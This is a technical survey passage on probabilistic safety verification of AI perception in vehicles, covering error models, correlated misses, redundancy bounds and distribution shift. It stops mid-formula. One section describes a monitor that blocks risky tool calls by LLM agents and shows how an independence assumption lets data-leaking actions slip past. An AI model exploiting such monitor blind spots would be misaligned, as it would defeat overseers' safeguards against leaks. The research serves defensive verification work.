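Every failure probability in this section is relative to a distribution of scenarios, which someone has to specify. Scenic is a programming language for writing such distributions. A Scenic program could place another car between 20 and 50 metres ahead, make it brake at a random moment and pick the weather at random. The software samples a starting scene from the program and passes it to a simulator, which runs it.

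VerifAI is a toolkit that tests systems in such scenes, and engineers often use it to search for violations. They can instead get a probabilistic guarantee by testing the system in scenes drawn independently from the Scenic program. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the system is tested as a single block, as it usually is, any change to one part invalidates all the previous runs. The guarantee for the whole block must also come from tests alone, even when engineers already know that some part works.

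### Chaining short scenarios

A long journey can be split into short scenarios, such as 20 steps in bright light followed by 20 in the dark. Watson and colleagues summarise each scenario with two tables. The first, b, gives the probability of an error from each starting state. The second, A, gives the probability of reaching each final state without an error. The error probability for two scenarios in a row is then

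b₁ + A₁b₂,

which means failing in the first scenario, or surviving it and failing in the second.

In one of their examples, the system has two safe states. A scenario that starts in the first state ends in an error with probability 0.2, in the first state with probability 0.6 and in the second with probability 0.2. If it starts in the second state, the probability of an error is 0.1. If the system starts in the first state and goes through the scenario twice, the total risk of an error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

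Watson and colleagues calculate their tables from Markov models based on confusion matrices, not from simulator runs. The same formula would work with simulated scenarios, but the engineer would need enough runs from every starting state, and the statistical errors would build up along the chain. The states would also have to include everything that carries over from one scenario to the next, such as dirt on a camera lens, and not just position and heading.

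For the taxiing aircraft, the order of the scenarios affects the worst-case error probability. From a mostly well-centred start, it is 0.323 when bright light is followed by darkness and 0.368 when darkness comes first, probably because the aircraft has drifted off course by the time the light improves.

If nobody knows the order, a general rule still gives a bound. The engineer looks for a condition on the probabilities of the starting states such that each scenario fails with probability at most ε, and the surviving runs satisfy the condition again at the end. Any sequence of k scenarios then fails with probability at most

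1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

Watson and colleagues found such a condition with ε = 0.306 for bright and dark taxiing scenarios in any order, so the bound is already 67 per cent after three scenarios.

Their other case is a model race car that steers by lidar, on tracks made of straight segments, left turns and right turns. From a mostly good start, its risk over four segments is 0.338 for left turns, 0.069 for right turns and zero for straights. For tracks without left turns, the general rule gives a valid but loose bound on the risk of 0.13 per segment, or 0.43 over four. However, engineers need data for only three kinds of segment to cover every track built from them. The calculation is also fast. The taxiing tables took 80 seconds to produce and can then be combined with almost no further computation, whereas PRISM needed 482 seconds for one sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

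### Joining tests, proofs and sensor specifications

ScenicProver divides the system by component instead of by time. Each component has a contract, and the engineer supports each contract with simulator tests, a proof or an explicit assumption. Tests give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, calculated using a Clopper-Pearson interval. A proof in the proof assistant Lean counts as a probability of 1. For an assumption, the engineer supplies whatever probability and confidence they can justify.

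If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This method is safer than multiplying the probabilities because it doesn't require the two components to fail independently. It does multiply the confidence levels, which assumes that the engineer gathered the evidence for each contract independently.

Vin and colleagues first apply the tool to an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, and Vin and colleagues prove in Lean that the median is accurate whenever the radar and laser both are, whatever the camera's reading. The conditions for both guarantees hold in 35 per cent of scenes, so the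 tool can run all its tests on the other 65 per cent. Vin and colleagues also assume a 0.99 probability that full braking slows the car as specified.

The second system is a drone that flies along a wall in wind, using satellite positioning and a camera-based position estimate. For this system, the assumed specifications cover 53 per cent of scenes.

| System | Confidence | Guaranteed safety after 8 hours, without sensor specifications | With sensor specifications |
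|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 99.8% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone | 99.9% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

Because 53 per cent of the drone's scenes are already covered, each hour of simulation is about twice as useful, and the permitted failure rate falls from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent.

The braking result is harder to explain. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes of testing with the specifications gave a stronger guarantee than 8 hours without them, a 32-fold difference in testing time. Skipping 35 per cent of scenes should make testing only about 1.5 times as productive. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes failed in scenes where the specifications rule out failures. In that case, most of the improvement would come from trusting the manufacturers' specifications.

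Writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand took significant time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, which is about as complex, in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorems from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by Claude Code can't produce a false guarantee.

Neither example contains a real perception network. The braking system's camera is simulated by a formula that adds a little random noise to the true distance. Vin and colleagues call both systems somewhat simplified and plan a larger industrial study.

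### A real network in a model of a railway

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) ran a real neural network in a simulation of a train that has to cross a small shunting yard and obey the signals. They had already modelled the yard and the steering system in B, a formal language long used in railway engineering, and verified that the train is safe if its perception is perfect. They had then added error probabilities by hand. In the 2024 study, the errors come from the network, a version of the detector YOLOv8.

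At each step, the software picks a random image that matches the train's position and the state of the signals, taken from videos of the real track. The network processes the image, and the formal model updates the train's permitted movement. Two safeguards can intervene. The safety shield uses a map of the signals to ignore detections where no signal exists and to stop the train if the network detects nothing where a signal should be. The certificate checker uses conventional image processing to check whether a detected signal has the expected features, and rejects the detection if it doesn't.

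The researchers simulated 500 runs for each combination.

| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |
| Shield, and checker for all signals except stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |

Without safeguards, the network repeatedly detected stop signals that weren't there, and the train stopped at the first one. The train was completely safe because it hardly moved, so a safety rule needs a companion rule requiring the vehicle to make progress.

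Adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. The checker removed every false detection, but it also rejected many real stop signals, and the shield could not always compensate. If the network had correctly recognised a signal as "proceed" and the signal then changed to "stop", the shield no longer applied, so the train ran past the signal when the checker rejected the detection. Testing each safeguard alone would not have revealed this interaction. With 500 runs, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 6 percentage points, so the drop from 82.8 to 63.0 per cent is clearly real, while the difference between 82.8 and 80.4 per cent could be due to chance.

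Gruteser and colleagues point out that they could have measured a confusion matrix instead. In this set-up, it would have given much the same answer, because the software picks each image independently from those that match the current state, as a Markov model with measured error rates assumes. On a real train, the system would receive a continuous sequence of similar images. The researchers tried a commercial train simulator but found it difficult to connect to the formal model, and tools like CARLA are still rare for railways.

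### Simulation compared with error models

A full simulation with continuous video avoids the most doubtful assumptions in the Markov models. Errors in successive frames can be related in any way, and the aircraft turns gradually instead of jumping from one bin to the next. Tracking software that combines detections over time can run as it would on the vehicle.

With DeepDECS, one set of measured error rates was enough to compare every controller on a grid of settings. Simulation would need thousands of new runs for each of those controllers. It also requires a probability for everything, including a pedestrian's choices, so Watson and colleagues consider it unsuitable for models that leave such choices open.

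An engineer can measure an error model on photographs from the real camera, whereas a simulator has to generate the images. Bensalem and colleagues warn that a network may respond differently to a photo-realistic image than to a real one. For example, simulated wet asphalt may look real to a person but lack the reflections that confuse the detector. Even if the images were perfect, the simulated scenarios could occur with the wrong frequencies. Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution of scenarios is known, and acknowledge that a mismatch with reality could lead to overconfidence. Running more simulations fixes neither problem. Three million simulated journeys without a failure would put the simulated failure rate below one in a million, but the real rate could still be a hundred times higher.

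The two methods can be checked against each other where failures are common, as in Cleaveland and colleagues' CARLA test. If a few hundred runs contradict an error model when the crash rate is 66 per cent, nobody should trust the model's estimate of a one-in-a-million rate. Agreement is weaker evidence about how well the model predicts rare failures, because those may have causes that never appeared in the runs.

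## Errors that occur together

In the original braking example, the network missed the obstacle in each of three frames with probability 0.1, independently, and the car failed once in 1,000 approaches. Now suppose that after a miss, the network misses the obstacle again in the next frame with probability 0.8. The car fails with probability

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064,

or 64 times as often. The miss rate in the first frame is still 0.1. It stays at 0.1 in the other two frames as well if a miss follows a detection with probability 0.022, since 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022 is about 0.1. A confusion matrix counts single frames, so it would look the same for both networks.

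| Condition for braking | Failure, independent misses | Failure, persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| One detection in three frames | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| One detection in five frames | 0.00001 | 0.041 |
| Two detections in three frames | 0.028 | 0.096 |

Two extra frames reduce the risk a hundredfold if misses are independent, but only by about a third if they persist. An engineer who trusted the middle column might buy a faster camera that improves safety very little.

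Dependence can also make a system safer, as with the flickering detector that misses exactly every second frame.

### Why misses come in runs

At 30 frames per second, successive images of a street are nearly identical. If low sun blinds the camera in one frame, the sun will still be there in the next, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian for many frames. The network's weights don't change between frames either, so an error in one frame tends to recur in the next.

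Mitra and colleagues describe the usual perception error model, in which the error probabilities depend only on the present state. That state contains quantities such as distance and heading but not the glare, so the model draws a new error at every step without regard to earlier ones. The theorem that Cleaveland and colleagues prove for their braking system likewise assumes that the detection probability depends only on the car's present state. If misses persist from step to step, the theorem no longer guarantees that the computed safety is conservative.

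In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested how much the persistence of perception errors matters. They ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator and replaced its perception with hand-made error models. In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while a two-state Markov chain made that vehicle disappear and reappear. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

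Short interruptions were dangerous in a different scenario, where a pedestrian walked across the car's path. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to recognise them as the same person, so it could not work out the pedestrian's speed. As the probability of losing track approached one half, the car stopped predicting that their paths would cross and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this to the Tempe crash. Whether a pattern of errors is harmful therefore depends on how the controller uses the detections.

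*Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison for traffic lights that adapt to what passing self-driving cars detect. Two error models omit about the same number of vehicles on average. One drops them at random, while the other imitates a real lidar, so a truck or bus hides everything behind it for some time. These lasting gaps lead the system to underestimate delays, while random losses do less harm because they are brief and scattered.

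### Adding memory to the model

A Markov chain can represent persistent misses if its state includes the result of the previous frame. The model checker then works as before, on a model with up to twice as many states. The greater difficulty is getting enough data, because each true state now needs two miss rates, one after a detection and one after a miss, and misses are rare in a good network. If 1,000 test frames contain 100 misses, only about 100 frames show what happens after a miss. They determine the miss rate after a miss, 0.8, to within about 0.08, so the system risk could be anywhere between 0.052 and 0.077.

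Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such a model to real recordings. They ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 driving scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, and compared its output with the human labels. The model has a separate two-by-two table of transition probabilities for each combination of zone around the car and visibility level. Each zone spans 30 degrees and 10 metres, and there are four visibility levels, so there are 48 combinations for every 10 metres of range. Each combination has seven parameters, two for misses and five for errors in position.

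Many of these combinations contain few examples, so Piazzoni and colleagues pull each estimate towards those of the neighbouring zones, most strongly where data are scarcest. The labels come only twice a second, so the fitted chain describes misses at half-second intervals and can't show whether a detector flickers in between. The model also omits false alarms, and the paper leaves weather to future work.

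A continuous-time chain does not tie the model to one frame rate. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one for cruise control, where a car has to keep a set distance behind another. In the paper's first experiment, the network's misses of the car ahead begin at a rate of 0.5 per second and end at a rate of 4 per second. A miss therefore lasts a quarter of a second on average, and the network misses the car 11 per cent of the time.

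These rates also show the limits of a faster camera. The probability that the network misses the car ahead throughout a given half-second is

0.11 × e^(−4 × 0.5) = 0.015,

and no frame rate can bring the risk of missing it in every frame below that. A model with independent misses would put the risk at practically zero for 15 frames.

Yan and colleagues use the chain to design a controller that reacts only to relative speed while the distance is missing. They prove that the average squared deviation from the desired distance and speed stays bounded, which is not the same as a bound on the probability of a collision. In simulations where the lead car varied its speed and was missed 43 per cent of the time, their controller kept its distance. Three common alternatives did not, and collisions occurred. But the controller has to detect when it has lost the car ahead, which is plausible for a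 car it was following a moment ago and much less so for a pedestrian it has never detected. The method also assumes that the rates are known and constant, although Yan and colleagues acknowledge that weather, traffic and light can change them. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) extends this kind of error model with a bounded bias, such as a distance estimate that is always slightly too long.

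### Adding the weather

Sometimes one miss does not cause the next, and both have a common cause that lasts for the whole journey. Take the earlier detector that misses 2 per cent of obstacles in dry weather and 42 per cent in rain, with rain a fifth of the time. If misses are independent once the weather is known, the three-frame car fails with probability

0.8 × 0.02³ + 0.2 × 0.42³ = 0.015,

fifteen times what its average miss rate of 0.1 suggests. A model with the weather in its state gives this result. A model that remembers only the previous frame gives 0.013 for three frames, which is close, but 0.0016 instead of 0.0026 for five. Several misses in a row are stronger evidence of rain than a single one, and a one-frame memory discards that evidence.

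Each condition added to the state splits the test images into smaller groups, and somebody has to label the weather in every image. The model also needs a probability of rain. If nobody can supply one, the analyst can treat the weather as a choice without probabilities and accept the rainy-day risk of 0.42³, or 0.074.

### Counting whole approaches

Another remedy is to measure errors per encounter instead of per frame. *The missing link* (2021) builds a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, around sequences of errors. For example, several wrong position estimates in a row can make the system misjudge an oncoming car's speed and lead to a dangerous left turn. The network processes single frames, so the argument needs a formula that links frame errors to dangerous sequences. The formula may differ between conditions, because rain or snow can cause a series of wrong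 estimates. For the braking car, the formula would be m³ if misses are independent and 0.1 × 0.8² in the persistent case.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a model that determines once, when the car enters a hazardous situation, whether perception overlooks the hazard. The model makes no assumption about individual frames, but engineers must test complete approaches, which takes more work than testing single images. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 approaches, they need about 3,000 approaches without a failure.

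### Two detectors and one obstacle

Engineers add a second detector in the hope that it will see what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 1 per cent of obstacles. Let A be the event that the first detector misses an obstacle and B the event that the second does. Both miss it only if A happens, and only if B happens, so

P(A and B) ≤ min( P(A), P(B) ) = 0.01.

For the lower limit, the probability that at least one of them misses is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). This can't exceed 1, so

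P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 = −0.98,

which is no restriction here, and the lower limit is zero. These are the Fréchet bounds, and both are attainable. Out of 10,000 obstacles, each detector misses 100. Two copies of the same network miss the same 100 obstacles, and two detectors with entirely different weaknesses have no misses in common. Independence predicts a single shared miss. The separate error rates are compatible with all three outcomes, so they can't show whether the second detector was worth buying.

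If the errors of the freight train's six detectors are independent, the train misses 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ obstacles per hour. In the worst case, all six miss the same 4 per cent of obstacles, and the train misses one every 300 hours. Even a weak common cause could push the rate above the tolerable 10⁻⁷ per hour. Snow or darkness would do so if it hid just two obstacles in a million from all six cameras.

Different types of sensor should have fewer weaknesses in common. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, base their case for redundancy on approximate independence, which allows joint errors to be up to c times as frequent as independence predicts:

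P(A and B) ≤ c × P(A) × P(B).

With c = 10, both detectors would miss the same obstacle at most once in 1,000 obstacles. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that they cause different errors: the camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a nonexistent object because particles in the air reflect its beam. This physical argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a value for c. About 3,000 test obstacles without a joint miss would support c = 10 for this pair, and 30,000 would support c = 1.

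The networks that process the data can also share weaknesses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports experiments with networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions. It concludes that independence cannot be assumed even when networks use different sources of data, though it calls the results preliminary and did not test a real camera with a real lidar. Ordinary software can also be a common cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists sensor faults that include crashes in driver software that stop the data and firmware filters that discard valid detections. Two sensors that run the same faulty code can fail together even if they work on different physical principles.

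### The worst case over every correlation

A system that combines several uncertain components can be at greater risk when only some of them fail together than when all of them do. Suppose the braking car needs two detections in three frames and has a 0.1 chance of a miss in each frame. If the misses are perfectly correlated, the risk of failure is 0.1. If they always come in pairs, the risk rises to 0.15, because two misses are enough to cause a failure and the same miss rate produces more pairs than triples.

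Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute such worst cases automatically in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. They study software agents in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as file commands and email. A monitor checks each call before it runs and blocks it if the risk of breaking a policy is too high. The monitor relies on detectors of sensitive data and on redaction tools, which all make errors. Limits on each error rate are known, for example from Clopper-Pearson intervals, but how the errors are related is not.

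In their main example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leak if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. The three facts can each be true or false, so there are eight possible situations w. The optimisation chooses a probability μ(w) for each:

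maximise the sum of μ(w) over all situations with a leak,

subject to the μ(w) being non-negative, adding up to 1 and matching the three known probabilities. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve exactly. One worst case is:

| Situation | Probability | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitive, B harmless, redaction fails | 0.1 | Yes |
| A and B sensitive, redaction works | 0.2 | Yes |
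| A sensitive, B harmless, redaction works | 0.6 | No |
| A and B harmless, redaction works | 0.1 | No |

The highest possible risk is therefore 0.300, which occurs when the redaction fails only on sensitive files, but never when B is sensitive too. Assuming independence would give 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272, so a monitor that made this assumption and blocked anything with a risk of 0.3 or more would let the email through.

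The number of situations doubles with every fact, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a relaxation that keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. For 20 facts, that means 231 numbers instead of about a million. The numbers form a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, as it is for every real probability distribution. Some matrices that meet this condition don't correspond to any real distribution, so the computed maximum may be too high, but it can't be too low. If engineers know that two errors are independent or positively correlated, they can add that as a constraint.

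The tests used recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, without those too complex for an exact calculation. An action counted as a violation if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a chosen limit. For the benchmark of shell commands, Intercode-NL2Bash, the monitors blocked these shares of violations:

| Risk limit | Independence, rates drawn at random from their intervals | Independence, highest rates | Worst case over correlations |
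|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70.2% | 83.0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 63.6% | 93.9% | 100% |

The last column follows from the theorem, since a bound that is never too low can't miss a violation. At least 98 per cent of the actions this monitor blocked on each benchmark were violations, which is a more informative result. In the middle columns, using the highest error rates in each interval removed most of the missed violations at two of the three limits, which suggests that the independence assumption was not the main problem there.

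Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. One sensitive file is enough to cause a leak, so when sensitive files tend to occur together, more cases contain none and a leak is less likely. When all input files were positively correlated and the limit was 0.2, only 61 per cent of the actions blocked by the method that assumes independence were violations, compared with 98 per cent for the relaxation.

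The relaxation averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on the two agent benchmarks. Praline, an earlier tool that also allows for correlation, took 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. On a third set of problems, about leaks from cryptographic software, the relaxation was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the error rates in the agent tests at random, so the results show how well the calculation works, not how often real agents leak data. They also assume that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often. The main limitation they name is that the bound can rise to 1 over long runs. If an agent merges 100 files, each sensitive with probability 0.01, the worst-case risk is 1, compared with 0.63 if the files are independent.

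A vehicle that takes thousands of control steps would have the same problem, so engineers would also need to measure how errors are related. For the braking car, the miss rate of 0.1 alone gives a worst-case probability of 0.1 of missing all three frames. If tests also show that two successive frames are both missed 8 per cent of the time, the worst case falls to 0.08, not far above the Markov chain's 0.064. But even if every pair of frames were independent, the worst case would be 0.01, ten times the figure for full independence.

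### How many images a recording is worth

Correlation also affects the test data, because n successive frames of a recording contain less information than n independent images. For a long recording in which errors follow the two-state chain, a standard formula for the effective sample size is

n × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ),

where λ is the miss rate after a miss minus the miss rate after a detection. In the persistent example, λ = 0.8 − 0.022 = 0.778, so eight frames are worth one independent image. An engineer who finds 100 misses in 1,000 frames might report a miss rate of 10 per cent, give or take 1.9 percentage points. The correct margin is about 5.3 points.

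If something stays the same throughout each run, such as the weather, longer recordings eventually stop helping. With m frames per run and a correlation of ρ between any two frames of the same run, the effective sample size is

n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ).

For the detector that does badly in rain, ρ is 0.28 if each run is either rainy or dry throughout. A data set like the one from CARLA, with 181,000 frames from 500 runs, would then give about as much information as 1,750 independent images. Recording ten times as many frames in each run would add the equivalent of fewer than 20 independent images. The value of ρ for the actual CARLA frames could be higher or lower.

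Cleaveland and colleagues compute their intervals as if all the frames were independent. In a bin 5 metres wide, each of the 500 runs contributes about nine frames, or roughly 4,400 in total. Near a detection rate of 50 per cent, that gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points. Keeping one randomly chosen frame per run would leave 500 images and a margin of 4.4 points, which is valid if the runs are independent. They also widen the intervals to allow for changes within a bin, and this may have covered the difference in their test, but they don't prove that it always will. If every run has the same car, road and light, even 500 runs may amount to far fewer independent tests.

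## Operating conditions that differ from the test data

The detector described earlier misses 2 per cent of obstacles in dry weather and 42 per cent in rain. In a city where it rains a fifth of the time, its average miss rate is 0.1, and 100,000 independent test images from that city would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.098 to 0.102. In a city where it rains three fifths of the time, the average is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.26. The confidence level accounts only for random variation in the images drawn from the first city. More images from there would narrow the interval around 0.1, but the second city's miss rate would still be outside it.

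Some changes leave an error table valid. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) separates changes in the controller from changes in the environment. A new controller may keep a taxiing aircraft closer to the centre line, so the aircraft visits some states more often. The error rates within each state stay the same unless the new controller alters the image in some other way, as harder braking does when it tips a car's camera towards the road. A new environment changes the rates within each state, which is why Watson and colleagues found a much higher risk for the taxiing aircraft in the dark than in bright light.

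### Checking an old model against a new environment

Peper and colleagues attribute all the randomness in the loop to an environment E, a probability distribution over everything except the vehicle's state that affects the image. In a new environment E′, the camera, network, controller and physics stay the same, but the error rates may differ. The method has three steps:

1. Collect labelled data in E, compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each error rate, and build an interval MDP.
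2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of success, 1 − β, that the intervals allow.
3. Collect labelled data in E′ and compute the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there lie inside the old intervals.

The first two steps give a guarantee for the old environment:

P_data( P_run( success in E ) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the chance that the test data produce a wrong set of intervals.

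The third step uses Bayes' rule. For each state, the analyst starts with a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which treats every possible list of error rates as equally likely. If the network then gives the first of its K possible estimates n₁ times in that state, the second n₂ times, and so on, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Dirichlet with parameters 1 + n₁, …, 1 + n_K. A computer draws many lists of error rates from the posterior and counts how many fit inside the old intervals.

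The braking car's detector has only two outputs, so we can calculate the result exactly. Suppose it missed 10 of 100 obstacles in the old environment. The interval for its miss probability there is then 0.049 to 0.176.

| Test in the new environment | Probability that the new miss rate is inside the old interval |
|---|---|
| 1 miss in 10 images | 50% |
| 10 misses in 100 images | 97% |
| 12 misses in 100 images | 92% |
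| 20 misses in 100 images | 24% |
| 42 misses in 100 images | practically 0 |

A low score can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that the engineer has too few new images to tell.

With a miss rate of at most 0.176, the three-frame car fails in at most 0.55 per cent of approaches. After 12 misses in 100 new images, the engineer can state that this limit holds in the new environment with a probability of 92 per cent. The general form is

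P_posterior( P_run( success in E′ ) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − γ.

(The published theorem has E in the inner probability, but its proof uses E′.) The outer probability is now a degree of belief about the new error rates, and it depends on the uniform starting distribution as well as the data.

This guarantee no longer includes the error level α, because it holds whether or not the old intervals were right about the old environment. The intervals now serve only as a set of error rates that the model checker has already analysed. An engineer could deliberately widen them, which would make the new rates more likely to fall inside but lower the guaranteed chance of success. Peper and colleagues observed this trade-off in both of their experiments.

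An alternative is to build a new model from the new data, which requires the same labelled images as the Bayesian check but no starting distribution. Twelve misses in 100 images give an interval of 0.064 to 0.200 for the miss rate, so with 95 per cent confidence the car fails in at most 0.8 per cent of approaches. The Bayesian check is more attractive if a manufacturer wants to verify a range of error rates once and let each airport test whether its own conditions fit that range.

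The published algorithm for the first step also has two gaps. It divides α among the possible estimates in one state but does not divide it among the states, as Cleaveland and colleagues' method does, so the guarantee for the whole model does not follow. It computes intervals only for estimates that occurred in the data, which raises the same problem as the zeros in TaxiNet's tables. A change of environment makes this problem worse, because new conditions may produce errors that never occurred under the old conditions.

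### What the experiments tested

The main experiment uses a simulated agent that must get within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The agent receives its own position but only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 across ten starting points.

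They then recorded 1,000 runs in each of several new environments. In four environments with no shift, the agent always succeeded, and the validity score 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. These scores are well below 1, probably because all the error rates in a tile have to fit their intervals at once. In ten other environments, a constant offset of 2.45 to 3 units in the estimates reduced the success rate to between 50.5 and 2.5 per cent, and the validity score was 0 in all ten.

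This separation is clean, but the cases were easy because the smallest offset was larger than the target's radius. Peper and colleagues left out all smaller shifts because they could not conclusively label them as inside or outside the model. An engineer would most need the score in those cases, but the experiment doesn't show whether the score falls gradually, drops at a harmless offset or stays high at a dangerous one.

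The size of the tiles had a very large effect on the results:

| Tile width | Guaranteed probability of success | Validity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

A large tile gives only a rough position for the agent, and the model checker assumes the worst possible movement at every step. Narrowing the tiles from 0.8 to 0.75 raised the guarantee tenfold.

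The bottom row doesn't match the main experiment, which also used tiles 0.5 wide and α = 0.05 but gave guarantees of 0.69 to 0.84. The comparison of environments gives a third figure, 0.58, as the lower limit. The validity score of 0.406 is also well below the 0.65 to 0.78 of the unshifted cases. Peper and colleagues do not explain these differences. Different settings may be the cause, since they give no starting point or noise level for the tile-size test and describe the noise in the main experiment as a constant variance of 0.5 in one place and a range of 0.5 to 4.0 in another. Until the differences are explained, the table is good evidence that tile size matters but poor evidence for any particular guarantee.

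The other experiment includes a real vision network, which estimates a car's position from a noisy picture. The car is the mountain car, a toy vehicle that has to climb a hill. The model has 1,008 tiles, with 100 pictures for each. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 0.9991 from two starting states, but in both the car is close to the goal and already moving towards it at or near top speed. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, the car would arrive within four steps from either state even if the controller applied full reverse throttle throughout, so the result is almost no evidence about the vision network. The experiment also did not include a changed environment, because the new data came from pictures with the same level of noise.

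### How a few bad states can go unnoticed

The validity scores above are medians over all the tiles. Peper and colleagues prefer the median because tiles with little new data get low scores even if nothing has changed, as with the single miss in ten images. But the median stays high even if error rates change completely in almost half the states, such as seven of the 15 in the taxiing model. If a different edge marking caused more errors only near the grass, where they are most dangerous, the median might not change.

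Peper and colleagues state their theorem for their "most conservative method", which takes the lowest score of any state. This is still not cautious enough, because the proof requires the error rates in all the states to fit at once. The method treats the states separately, so the probability that they all fit is the product of their scores. If each of 576 tiles had a score of 0.99, the product would be 0.3 per cent. A practical check would concentrate on the states that contribute most to the risk, as Peper and colleagues suggest for future work.

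Scarbro and Mangal use the old intervals while the vehicle is moving. Their shield tracks every belief about the true state that is consistent with the intervals and the estimates so far. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under all of those beliefs. The guarantee holds if the true error rates lie inside the intervals, which the shield can't check. The version with a guarantee works on smaller models, and a faster version based on sampling has no guarantee.

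### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction bounds a network's next error without modelling how errors arise. Suppose engineers have measured the network's distance error on 99 test images. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so there is at least a 95 per cent probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 measured errors.

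The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the 100 errors would be just as likely in any other order. In the dark, the next error will tend to rank near the top, so the 95 per cent guarantee no longer holds. A change of controller can have the same effect. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), even updating the safety margins may invalidate the guarantee, because the vehicles then behave differently and produce different errors. Such changes invalidate conformal bounds more easily than they invalidate a table of error rates for each state.

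Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited shift, in which no event's probability differs by more than r between the old and new environments. To keep 95 per cent coverage with r = 0.03, engineers can use the 98th percentile of the test errors instead of the 95th, since 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. With r = 0.05, they would need 100 per cent coverage in the old environment, which no finite set of test errors can guarantee. They also have to know r, which they cannot determine from the old data.

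Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the shift that r has to cover. They study a vehicle that plans its path among pedestrians and other vehicles, and assume that these road users' behaviour depends on something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model learns to produce data for different values of this quantity. While driving, the vehicle observes the current value, generates matching synthetic data, and computes a robust conformal bound from them. The margin r then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic data and reality. In a simulator, their planner violated the safety rule less often than an earlier conformal planner calibrated on one fixed data set. The method can't allow for changes that the chosen quantity doesn't reflect, such as the arrival of electric scooters at the same traffic density.

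Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the bound as new errors come in. Rahaman and colleagues point out that it guarantees only average coverage over time, not safety at each moment. It also requires the true value soon after each prediction. A car can observe the path a pedestrian actually took a few seconds later, but a camera-guided aircraft may never receive its true position.

### One guarantee for many distributions

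Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, seek a guarantee that holds for a whole family of distributions without samples from any shifted one. They treat the complete system as a black box that turns a starting condition x into a performance score y. The family consists of all distributions of x with the form

(1 − c)P + cQ,

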